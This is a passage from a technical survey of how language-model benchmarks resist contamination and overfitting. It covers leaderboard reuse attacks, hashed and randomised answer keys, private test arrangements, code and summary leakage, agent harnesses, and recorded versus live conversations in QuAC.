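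Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, which hides the small fluctuations that the attack exploits. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the platform Kaggle, the ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the method does little harm to honest participants.

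The Ladder was designed for a single score, but modern leaderboards show many. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks that each had five to ten criteria. Their attacker submitted systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the promising systems by majority vote. The final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the average score, and in 95.2% when it revealed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

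GLUE publishes a score for each task, which is the richer kind of feedback. But the attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. At two submissions a day, the first would take nearly three years and each of the others about 45. A quota is therefore a real defence, provided nobody can get around it by opening, say, 30 accounts. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem, and they cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

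### Publishing a hash of the answer

A scoring server needs an operator whom everyone trusts, and it has to stay online. Bricman's hashmarks need no server, because anyone can mark a model against the published hashes. He designed them for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key would itself be a hazard. The procedure has five steps:

1. The experts agree on a format for answers, such as the standard name of a chemical.
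2. An expert writes a question and hashes the answer together with the question, using a deliberately slow function.
3. Other experts answer the same question and hash their answers in the same way. An auditor keeps the question only if enough of them answered and their hashes agree. The auditor never sees an answer in plain text.
4. The auditor publishes the question and the hash.
5. A tester puts the model's answer into the agreed format, hashes it with the question and compares the two hashes.

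If $H$ is the hash function, $q$ the question, $a$ the reference answer and $\hat{a}$ the model's answer, the model gets the point when

$$H(q, \hat{a}) = H(q, a)$$

Hashing the question along with the answer gives two questions different hashes even if they have the same answer. An attacker therefore can't compute one table of hashes and use it on the whole benchmark.

Nobody can run the function backwards, but an attacker can hash every plausible answer until one matches, so the function is deliberately slow. With the settings Bricman suggests, one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. The table shows the most time an attacker would need for one question.

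| Answer | Possible answers | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| A technical term from a list of five million | 5,000,000 | 9.5 years |

A slower hash function would not protect the answers in the first two rows. An honest tester needs one hash per question, which takes almost ten days on one core for a test as long as MMLU. An attacker needs at most four per question, which takes up to 39 days on one core or 15 hours on a 64-core machine. Doubling the time per hash doubles both times, so their ratio is still at most the number of possible answers, which is small for labels. Classification tasks are therefore the worst material for hashing, though they are among the easiest for a contamination-resistant dataset, which hides the question.

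Even a long list of candidate answers gives less protection than its length suggests, because an attacker can use a language model to rank them by plausibility. If the right term is among the model's best 100 guesses, the attacker finds it in under two hours. Bricman acknowledges this and replies that a model whose guesses are that good already has some of the knowledge being tested. That reply is reasonable for a test of dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't address contamination, since an attacker who recovers the answers can post them for later models to train on.

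Hashing also fails when an answer has several correct wordings, because changing one character produces an unrelated hash. A model that answers "CO2" gets no credit if the expert hashed "carbon dioxide". An agreed format can settle capital letters and abbreviations. Bricman suggests SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, but ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC unless the experts also agree on a rule for choosing between them. No such rule is practical for an explanation in a full sentence. A sentence with five places that each allow four interchangeable words already has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ correct versions. Hashing therefore needs answers that are hard to guess but can be written in only one way, and few existing benchmarks consist of such answers.

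Encryption works for answers that can be worded in different ways, because the scorer can decrypt the reference answer and compare meanings. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark about computer architecture, stores its solutions as encrypted files that its software decrypts only in memory. This keeps web crawlers from reading the solutions, but a person who has the software can still recover them. The language model that acts as judge also receives the solutions, so users must agree to run the judge themselves or use a provider that guarantees not to train on them. As a further check, *QuArch* keeps some questions entirely private and requires a run on them before a model can join the leaderboard.

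### Publishing one of several correct answers

*CapBencher*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leaves the published answers readable but makes them partly random. The evaluator rewrites each question so that several answers are correct, then picks one of them at random as the official solution. An invented example:

> How many days are there in a week? Add either 1 or 2 to the number, as you like.
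> Both 8 and 9 are correct, but only 9 is published as the answer.

A model that can solve the question cannot determine which of the two correct answers the evaluator picked, so it matches the published answer half the time. With $m$ equally likely correct answers, the expected accuracy is at most $1/m$ for a model that has not been exposed to the published answers. A score well above $1/m$ is a sign that the model has been exposed to them.

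Suppose the test has 1,000 such questions with two correct answers each. A perfect model that has not seen leaked answers would match 500 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 15.8$. A score of 520 does not show that answers leaked, because luck alone produces a score that high about 11% of the time. The probability of 540 or more is about 0.6%, so an evaluator using the usual 5% threshold would conclude that answers had leaked.

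*CapBencher* reports that the test accurately detects overfitting across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods, and that models keep the same ranking on the modified questions. The test doesn't require access to a model's weights or training data.

The alarm is much more sensitive for strong models than for weak ones. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the unmodified questions and $c$ the share of published answers it has memorised. If wrong answers never match by accident, its expected score passes the ceiling when

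$$c + (1-c)\frac{a}{m} > \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c > \frac{1-a}{m-a}$$

With two correct answers per question, a model with 95% accuracy exceeds the ceiling once it has memorised 5% of the key, while a model with 70% accuracy can memorise 23% without exceeding it. A developer who knows the ceiling can also cheat and keep the score below it. The alarm detects only memorisation of the published, randomised answers. A model that learned from a leaked copy of the original key would get the same score as one that could answer every question correctly without it.

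Randomness also makes it harder to compare models with similar accuracy. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 85% would average 45% and 42.5% on the modified test, so the gap halves while the noise grows. The evaluator would need about nine times as many questions to separate them as reliably as before. The models keep the same order on average, but on a short test chance may reverse the order of two with similar scores.

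Unlike hashing, the method works with yes-no labels. An evaluator could ask for "red" or "blue" if a review is positive and "green" or "yellow" if it is negative. The published word reveals the label to any reader, but a model that has memorised the words will still score above 50%.

### Labels that a model can guess from part of the input

All these methods depend on a model needing the whole question to find the answer. Researchers check this with a partial-input baseline, in which they remove an essential part of the input and measure how much better than guessing a model still does.

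*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) was an early study that did this for natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. The classifier reached 67.0% on one dataset, SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two parts of another, MultiNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. It could exploit the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. For example, "not" is a good clue to a contradiction. One writer, asked to contradict a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

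MultiNLI is one of the nine tests in GLUE. GLUE's server kept the test labels secret, yet a program that read only half of each item could guess more than half of MultiNLI labels. Wang and colleagues ran the same check on a small set of diagnostic examples they had written for GLUE. Their two classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, which is near chance, so careful writing can remove the clues that let a program guess the labels.

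Replacing human writers with a language model does not remove hypothesis-only biases. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a classifier on only the second sentences from SNLI. The classifier correctly predicted 72% of SNLI's labels and 88% of the labels in a set written by GPT-4.

In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent check is to show a model the answer options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy this way on MMMU Pro, a test with many questions about images and ten options per question. The model saw neither the image nor the question, and random guessing would give 10%.

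Such a score does not always mean that the item is bad. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote out. Some used shallow tricks, such as choosing the option that looked unlike the rest. Others inferred the missing question and then answered it, which takes real knowledge. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical exam questions from the four options alone. They may have inferred some questions and remembered others from training, and the rate alone doesn't show how many they inferred. Either way, an evaluator who hides the questions has to hide the options as well.

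Removing the options eliminates these shortcuts. In *From Small to Large*, the average gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the models had to answer in their own words. But a free answer can have many correct wordings, so the evaluator can't check it against a hash. *From Small to Large* used a language model as judge instead, and had to validate the judge too.

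### Tests that publish neither questions nor answers

If people can answer the questions by reading them and short hashed answers are easy to crack, an evaluator can keep both questions and answers private. But the model still has to be run on the questions, and neither companies nor evaluators want to hand over what they have, whether models or tests. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform with five ways to test a model on private questions.

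| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the model's weights | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test owner sends questions to a company's model | Test owner and company | Company | The company |
| The test owner runs an open model | Test owner | Everyone | The test owner |
| A third party runs both | Test owner and host | Company and host | The host |
| Secure hardware runs both | Test owner | Company | The hardware |
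| The two sides compute the result by a cryptographic protocol | Test owner | Company | The cryptography, and that both sides follow the protocol |

Sending questions to a company is the most common arrangement and the one that leaks the most. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models, through services whose terms did not rule out training on the data.

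Secure hardware is a processor that decrypts the model and the test only inside a protected area, which even the machine's operator can't read. The cryptographic protocol lets two computers calculate a result together while exchanging only numbers that look random. For LLaMA-2 7B and samples of 100 tokens, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.0530 seconds per sample on an ordinary machine, 0.0535 on secure hardware and 12.3 with the protocol. A test of 5,153 samples would take under five minutes on either machine and almost 18 hours with the protocol, which would also transfer about 199 terabytes. The protocol would need far more time and data transfer for a current model that reasons for thousands of tokens. Secure hardware is therefore the realistic choice where neither side will reveal its data.

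A model's answers can reveal private questions even when the question text is withheld. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored the prompts from a restricted benchmark only as hashes. A search of its data before publication still found 5,669 matches for fragments of the questions, in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. The paper released its derived results openly, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but put the raw outputs under the same access terms as the benchmark, which require permission.

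That loss is central to the argument over private benchmarks. Supporters say these benchmarks limit contamination and make it harder for developers to tune a model to a test they can't see. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare them to the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose questions stay confidential while its specifications and validation studies are public. They recommend that AI benchmarks also keep their content private and make their design public. They add that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people, because a student forgets most questions, while a company can log every question that reaches its servers.

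Advocates of full openness reply that a hidden test may be biased or wrong, and that outsiders can't check. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Stanford's HELM evaluation project publishes almost all its prompts, outputs and scoring programs, so anyone can investigate why a model failed. Nobody outside Scale AI can do that for SEAL, the company's set of private leaderboards. Scale AI also sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that the company's training data may resemble its test questions, which would give its customers an advantage even if no question leaked.

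*M-GATE* (2026), a private multilingual benchmark, argues that readers can trust its scores without seeing the questions, because it describes its method in full and has validated its judging models against professional annotators. It also publishes sample items that were never part of the live test. This shows that the marking is sound, but the hidden questions could still be bad.

Rajore and colleagues offer a way to check the questions themselves. An auditor inspects 100 items picked at random. If fewer than 95% of all the items were good, the chance that all 100 would pass is less than $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Before the audit, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item, which hides the item and prevents the owner from swapping it later. The owner must also prove that the test used for scoring is made up of the committed items. This is simple on secure hardware, because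 the machine can open the commitments itself.

The audit requires the owner to disclose 100 questions, and it addresses much of the argument for openness, at least where errors are concerned. It does not resolve the conflict of interest at a company like Scale AI, because the auditor judges items one at a time, and a test can favour a customer through its choice of topics even if every question is good. To detect that, outsiders would need to know how the owner chose the questions, which is part of the design that Truong and colleagues want made public. Government testing has an advantage here. NIST has long kept the images for its face-recognition tests secret, often even after a test is over, and Truong and colleagues attribute the wide acceptance of its results partly to NIST having no commercial stake in them.

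## Code and summaries, where the answer reveals the question

Hashing protects an answer only if it has a single correct wording, and publishing an answer beside a hidden question is safe only if the answer reveals little about the question. Programs and summaries meet neither condition, because a correct one can be written in many ways and reveals much of the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues still list both as compatible with their format because the inputs exist before the model answers.

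*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model receives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest in one pass. APPS has 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems, most of which ask for a complete program. CodeContests, which DeepMind released in 2022, contains problems from programming competitions. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with short highlights that editors wrote. In their standard form, none of these tests has feedback dependence, because every model gets the same inputs whatever it writes.

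### What a solution and its tests reveal

Here is an invented problem in HumanEval's style:

```python
def longest_gap(days):
    """Given the days of the year on which it rained, in order,
    return the largest number of dry days between one and the next.
    >>> longest_gap([3, 4, 9])
    4
    """
```

Suppose the evaluator hides all of this and publishes only the solution and three tests:

```python
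    return max(b - a - 1 for a, b in zip(days, days[1:]))

assert longest_gap([3, 4, 9]) == 4
assert longest_gap([10, 20]) == 9
assert longest_gap([1, 2, 3]) == 0
```

The solution compares each number with the next one and returns the largest gap. Each test gives an input and the output that a correct program must return. Together they reveal most of the problem:

| Part of the hidden problem | Revealed by the solution | Revealed by the tests |
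|---|---|---|
| The function's name | no | yes |
| The type of input and output | yes | yes |
| The rule | yes, exactly | partly, since other rules also fit three examples |
| Limits on the input (at least two days, in order) | partly, since the program crashes on a single day | partly, since every example respects them |
| The story about rain | no | no |
| The exact wording | no | no |

Only the story and the wording are lost completely, and a model can solve the problem without them. A developer could ask a language model to write a new description from the published solution and tests, which would produce a readable question with its answer without trying to decode the original. Ordinary pre-training doesn't need this step, because the solution and tests are already plain text.

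A rough count of bits shows why a program can reveal its question when a multiple-choice letter can't. Picking out one of MMLU's 14,042 questions takes $\log_2 14{,}042 \approx 13.8$ bits, but a letter supplies at most two. Picking out one of HumanEval's 164 problems takes only 7.4 bits, which a line like the one above easily supplies because it could solve few of the problems. A model that memorised the line in training can therefore connect it with the right problem when it reads the description during the test.

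The harm depends on how unusual the solution is. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. Programmers have surely written that line thousands of times, and Chen and colleagues trained their model, Codex, on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub. One more copy would teach a model almost nothing. But the solution to a hard competition problem contains the idea that the problem tests.

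Another reason encoding APPS or CodeContests now would achieve little is that both include problems from Codeforces, a competition website where anyone can read the original questions. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems, which is why they wrote HumanEval by hand.

### What a summary reveals

An invented reference summary in the style of CNN/DailyMail:

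> A fire destroyed the old cannery in Port Ellis early on Sunday, but all eleven night workers escaped unhurt.

With the article hidden, a reader still learns from the published summary what happened, where, when and to whom. The encoding hides the cause of the fire, the cost and the quotations, but a scorer that compares a model's summary with the published one gives no credit for those details. The published summary therefore reveals the part of the article that matters for the score. If the article were real, a reader could probably find all of it by searching for "cannery" and "Port Ellis".

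A leaked summary can also raise a score more than a leaked program. Suppose a model reads the article and writes "All eleven night workers escaped when fire destroyed the cannery in Port Ellis." This is a good summary, but its longest run of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, is only seven words long. With 13 words in the model's summary and 19 in the reference, its ROUGE-L score is

$$\frac{2 \times 7}{13 + 19} \approx 0.44$$

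A model that reproduces a memorised reference answer gets the full score of 1. Any correct program passes the tests in a code benchmark, so a leaked solution helps only on problems the model would otherwise have failed. When summaries are scored by the words they share with a reference, a leak helps on almost every item, because even a good new summary would usually score below 1.

### Running a program instead of comparing it

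Chen and colleagues argue that comparing a program with a single reference solution cannot work, because a very large number of different programs do the same thing. When they scored programs with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. HumanEval therefore scores programs by running them on tests, with an average of 7.7 per problem.

The same variety rules out hashing the solution, because even renaming a variable changes the hash. Even if the experts agreed on variable names and spacing, a correct program might use a loop or compute the gaps in another order. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so no agreed format can solve the problem in general.

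An evaluator could hash the expected outputs instead. The tester would run the program on each test input, hash the result together with the input, and compare the hashes. HumanEval has about 1,260 tests, so hashing the results would take about 21 hours on one core at the one minute per hash that Bricman suggests. But yes-or-no outputs are as easy to crack as yes-or-no labels, and the method fails when a problem accepts several outputs, such as any valid route through a maze.

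Withholding the tests altogether gives better protection, first of all against programs like this one:

```python
    return {3: 4, 10: 9, 1: 0}[days[0]]
```

The program looks up the first day in a table of three known answers, so it passes all three published tests without measuring a gap. It would almost certainly fail a hidden fourth test.

Hidden tests also prevent a tester from generating many programs and keeping the one that passes. Chen and colleagues measured the advantage this gives using Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. With one attempt per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, it solved 44.5% if they kept the program the model was most confident in and 77.5% if they used the tests to choose, a difference of 33 percentage points. HumanEval's tests are public, which *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists among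 the benchmark's known limitations because it makes contamination possible.

A hidden test may enforce a requirement that the problem never states. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, a common format for running AI agents in isolated environments. They found a JavaScript exercise in Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, whose instructions show a grid as lines of text. The hidden tests require arrays, so a program that follows the example fails. Their version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, avoids some of these misunderstandings by letting the model check its work against public tests before the scorer runs both the public tests and private ones.

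### Hiding the question and the tests

Encoding the questions may still help when the solutions are public, because the training data won't pair those solutions with the original descriptions, and models already learn from millions of functions that have no exam question attached. One could measure how much the missing descriptions matter by training one copy of a model on the solutions alone and another on solutions paired with their descriptions, then comparing their scores. For code, the evaluator can also withhold the solutions, since scoring requires only the tests, which can stay on a server. The release would then contain only the encoded problems.

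Even with the published answer removed, the tester can get another from the model under test, which reads the encoded problem and writes its program in plain text. In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95.7% of HumanEval in one turn. A tester with an equally good model would get correct programs for about 157 of the 164 encoded problems, and could infer the descriptions from them. A summarisation test has the same weakness, since the model's output is a readable summary of the hidden article.

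To prevent this, the evaluator would have to hide the outputs from the tester too, by running every model on a trusted host. But a host that already holds the model, the tests and the outputs can also hold the questions in plain text, making the encoding unnecessary. For code and summaries, encoding the question does little more than hide its original wording from web crawlers.

### The same problems with a terminal

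All of this assumes the model answers in one pass. If it has a terminal, it can run its program, read the error message and try again. The error message is an input that depends on an earlier output, so the benchmark now has feedback dependence, even though its problems and tests are the same.

Shi and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether such abilities affect the result. Their catalogue of 60 completed conversions divides as follows:

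| Mode | Definition | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The task assumes repeated interaction with an environment | 29 | SWE-bench Verified, GAIA |
| Modified-agentic | The original test is single-pass, but access to an environment measurably changes the result | 9 | BigCodeBench, SciCode |
| Non-agentic | The model answers from the prompt alone, and tools would not meaningfully change what the test measures | 22 | LiveCodeBench, Aider Polyglot |

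Eight of the nine modified-agentic benchmarks involve writing code. The other, PIXIU, covers financial language tasks.

Shi and colleagues describe the mode as a property of the benchmark, but some of their entries fit this poorly. They classify Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, as non-agentic, yet report that models score substantially higher when they write code to compute the answers. They also classify KUMO as non-agentic, although its solver takes actions in a game and receives the outcome of each. An evaluator therefore can't rely on these labels to tell whether inputs can be separated from outputs, and has to check how the test is run.

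The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Shi and colleagues ran three GPT and two Gemini models on ResearchCodeBench, a modified-agentic test of implementing methods from research papers. All five scored below 1% with Terminus-2, an agent program that gives a model only a command line, but between 42% and 87% with their developers' own agent programs. A gap this consistent probably reflects a problem with the Terminus-2 set-up rather than the models' programming ability.

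Dai and colleagues studied the change of format more directly by converting HumanEval, Aider Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified (500 real bug reports) into tasks for Lita, a deliberately simple agent. Each task describes the starting files, the goal, the expected final files and a way for the agent to check its work. Lita can edit files, run commands, search, and write down thoughts and plans.

On HumanEval, GPT-4.1 solved 84.8% of the problems in one turn and 98.2% in up to 30 turns. With a more elaborate agent called OpenHands, the same model scored 94.5% in one turn and 93.9% in 30, so extra turns don't always help. The changes on Aider Polyglot were much larger:

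| Model, using Lita | Solved within two test runs | Solved within 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 38.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.6% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.9% | 97.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 rises from last place to second, and GPT-5 falls from first to fourth. The top four in the right-hand column are only about six exercises apart, so their exact order means little. Claude Sonnet 4 eventually solved more than twice as many exercises as GPT-4o, but a reader who saw only the left-hand column would conclude that it was the weaker programmer. The left-hand column mostly measures how often a model gets a program right almost immediately, and the right-hand column mostly measures how well it recovers from mistakes.

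The choice of tools also affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 fixed 19.6% of the bugs with only a terminal and 35.6% with Lita's full set of tools. The difference was smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed 48.6% with only a terminal and 53.0% with the full set.

Several of these tests are now saturated, so new protection would matter mainly for their successors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all of HumanEval within 30 turns in 2025, and four models in the table scored above 95% on Aider Polyglot. In the 2026 evaluation by Shi and colleagues, the best score on LiveCodeBench was 92.7%, and several models solved every problem in HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 broken functions to repair.

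If a successor gives the model a terminal, an evaluator could still encode the opening message, but not the results of commands. In some of Lita's tasks, the detailed problem statement is in a file that the agent opens with a command, so encoding the opening message would leave the problem in plain text on the disk.

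## Conversations with recorded histories and with simulated users

In a conversation, as in a task with a terminal, later inputs can depend on the model's earlier outputs, but the replies come from a person instead of a program. Evaluators handle this by either replaying messages from an old conversation or having another language model play the user. Replayed messages are the same for every model, but they may not fit what the model being tested has said. A simulated user can avoid this mismatch by responding to the model, although it may not behave like a person.

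### Recorded questions in QuAC

QuAC (Question Answering in Context), released in 2018, is a set of recorded conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker asked questions about a text without seeing it. The other answered by quoting from the text, or replied that it contained no answer. In the test, a model takes the second worker's place and receives an F1 score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of its answer match the recorded answer.

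Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, compared this test with live conversations. In a live conversation, a person $H$ writes each question after reading the earlier answers, and the model $M$ answers from the text $T$ and the conversation so far:

$$Q_i \sim H(Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1})$$
$$A_i \sim M(T, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, Q_i)$$

The standard QuAC test uses recorded questions and also replaces the model's earlier answers with the recorded correct ones. Stars mark recorded material:

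$$A_i \sim M(T, Q_1^*, A_1^*, \dots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}^*, Q_i^*)$$

Even if the model got the first question wrong, its input for the second question contains the correct answer to the first. No input depends on an output, so the test is static. An evaluator can also keep the recorded questions but leave the model's own answers in the history:

$$A_i \sim M(T, Q_1^*, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}, Q_i^*)$$

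To see how well these automatic tests predict live performance, Li and colleagues collected 1,446 conversations between people and four models, containing 15,059 question-answer pairs on 100 texts from QuAC. In each conversation, the person asked 8 to 12 questions without seeing the text, then read it and marked the answers. Two more people checked the marks, and a majority vote settled any disagreement.

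The models are now of historical interest. BERT was a simple baseline that read the text and the last two question-answer pairs. GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD had extra components that related a question to earlier turns.

| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded correct answers as history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| The model's own answers as history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
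| Live conversation, marked by people (accuracy) | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

F1 and accuracy are different scales, so only the models' rankings can be compared. GraphFlow beats BERT when the history contains the correct answers, but loses to it in live conversation with people. When the history contains the models' own answers instead, the ranking matches the one from live conversation.

The reversal is weaker evidence against recorded histories than it looks, because GraphFlow scores higher than BERT in both tests when only answerable questions are counted. The scores are 66.6 to 61.8 F1 with the recorded history and 83.2% to 75.9% with people. The full rankings still differ, since GraphFlow comes first of the four models with the recorded history and third with people.

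BERT's overall lead in live conversation comes from questions that the text doesn't answer. It recognised 95.2% of them, compared with 72.5% for GraphFlow, and people also asked it more of them (34.6% of its questions, compared with 20.6%). Li and colleagues suggest that a model that says more gives people more to follow up on, even when it is wrong. If both models had faced the 20.2% share of unanswerable questions in QuAC itself, with the same accuracy on each kind of question, their scores would have been

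$$\text{BERT: } 0.202 \times 95.2 + 0.798 \times 75.9 \approx 79.8$$
$$\text{GraphFlow: } 0.202 \times 72.5 + 0.798 \times 83.2 \approx 81.0$$

GraphFlow would then have ranked first. BERT won the live test partly because its answers prompted people to ask questions it was good at declining. A live conversation is closer to real use than a recorded one, but it doesn't give every model the same questions.

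### Questions that no longer fit the conversation

Using a model's own answers as the history creates another problem. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations in which ExCorD answered the recorded questions, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. They identified three causes:

- **A word had lost its referent (44.0%).** The recorded answer named a band's first song, and the next question was "How did it fare?" The model had replied that the text didn't name a song, so "it" referred to nothing.
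- **The question no longer followed from the conversation (39.1%).** The recorded answer mentioned that the preacher Billy Graham had caught mumps, and the next question asked whether he retired after the diagnosis. The model's answer had not mentioned mumps.
- **The correct answer had changed (16.9%).** The recorded answer was about a musician rejoining a band, while the model's was about another musician leaving. The next question, about what followed "this change in crew", now concerned a different event.

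In 37.0% of the cases where a word had lost its referent, the model had made no mistake but had given a different correct answer to an open question. When the correct answer changes, the test also has grading dependence, because the stored reference answer is right only for the recorded conversation.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. Their program works out what each pronoun or similar phrase refers to, once with the recorded history and once with the model's. If the results differ, it replaces the phrase with the name from the recorded conversation, so that "it" becomes the title of the song. The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. It correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it found, so it repaired about half of all the invalid questions ($0.72 \times 0.68 \approx 0.49$).

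The repair made little difference to the scores. ExCorD's F1 rose from 61.2 to 61.9, and the order of the models stayed the same. Li and colleagues also checked, for each text, whether the model that scored higher on the repaired test was the one human judges preferred. This was true less than 70% of the time for every pair of models. Replacing the invalid questions with human-written versions that made sense on their own usually did slightly worse, because the added details confused the models.

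Recorded histories remain common. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, uses the correct history by default so that every model gets the same input. It also tests models with their own replies in the history, because a history written in an unfamiliar style may disadvantage some models.

Agents that use tools can diverge from the recorded conversation sooner. *Tokengeist* (2026) replayed recorded conversations, keeping the original user and tool messages while two small models rewrote every assistant turn. In 16.4% to 20.2% of those turns, it had to specify whether the model should reply or call a tool, because the model would otherwise have chosen differently from the recorded assistant. Typically, the model would have called a tool where the recorded assistant had asked the user for a missing detail.

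Two other sets of recorded conversations have similar limits. In CoQA, the person asking could see the text, but many of the questions still refer back to earlier answers. MultiWOZ contains conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays an assistant who finds hotels, restaurants and trains. A recorded history can be used to test whether a model can list what the tourist has asked for so far, but not whether it could handle the booking itself, because the recorded tourist can't answer questions that the original assistant didn't ask.

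### Caches for later turns

Al-Lawati and colleagues list QuAC, CoQA and MultiWOZ as doubtful cases for their format, in which questions are published as key-value caches. Whether QuAC fits the format should depend on which conversation history the evaluator uses.

If the history uses recorded answers, the evaluator can encode the whole conversation in advance. Later text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so one cache can serve every turn. For each turn, the tester truncates the cache at the end of the question the model has to answer, and the evaluator supplies the extra hidden state needed to continue from there.

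If the history consists of the model's own answers, the stored cache is wrong from the first answer onwards. At turn two, the evaluator's cache and the tested model's conversation cover different text:

$$\text{stored: } [T, Q_1^*, A_1^*, Q_2^*] \qquad \text{needed: } [T, Q_1^*, A_1, Q_2^*]$$

The entries for $A_1^*$ represent an answer that the model didn't give. The entries for $Q_2^*$ are wrong too, even though the question's wording is the same, because above the first layer each token's keys and values also reflect the tokens before it. In "How did it fare?", the entries for "it" contain information about the song in the recorded answer. A model that continued from this cache would still be tested with the correct history.

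Encoding the second question separately doesn't solve the problem, because the entries for "it" would then not reflect the earlier conversation. The evaluator also can't prepare a cache for every possible first answer. A QuAC answer can be any continuous stretch of the text, so a 400-word text allows $400 \times 401 / 2 = 80{,}200$ different answers. By turn three, the two earlier answers would allow more than six billion histories.

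A partial remedy is to encode only the text $T$ and publish the questions in readable form. The text comes first and is the same for every model, so its cache remains valid whatever the model outputs. The model reads each question as it arrives and adds it to the cache. This hides the longest part of the input, but the questions reveal some of it. For example, a reader who sees that Billy Graham might have retired "after his mumps diagnosis" learns something about the hidden text. The answers reveal even more because they are direct quotations from it.

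An evaluator could instead keep the answers on a server. This works if the history contains the model's own answers, because the tester needs only the questions. If the history contains the reference answers, the tester needs the first one to construct the second input, so the server must release each answer after the model has replied, or the evaluator must run the model on its own machine.

### Tasks split across several turns

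QuAC turned conversations into a fixed test. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with fixed tasks that have known answers and splits each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. One school mathematics problem asks how much profit a man makes after buying a house for $80,000, spending $50,000 on repairs and increasing its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks for the profit, then supplies the numbers one at a time.

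The procedure works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It knows the whole instruction and sends the first piece, which states the general aim.
2. The model under test replies however it likes.
3. If the reply attempts an answer, a program extracts it and the original benchmark's scorer marks it.
4. If there is no correct answer yet, the simulated user chooses the piece that best fits the conversation, rephrases it lightly and sends it.
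5. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or no pieces remain. The best attempt counts.

Language models helped split the instructions, and people reviewed every result, which took about three hours per 100 tasks. The six types of task were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software functions, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated each conversation ten times. The resulting conversations, more than 200,000 in total, cost about $5,000.

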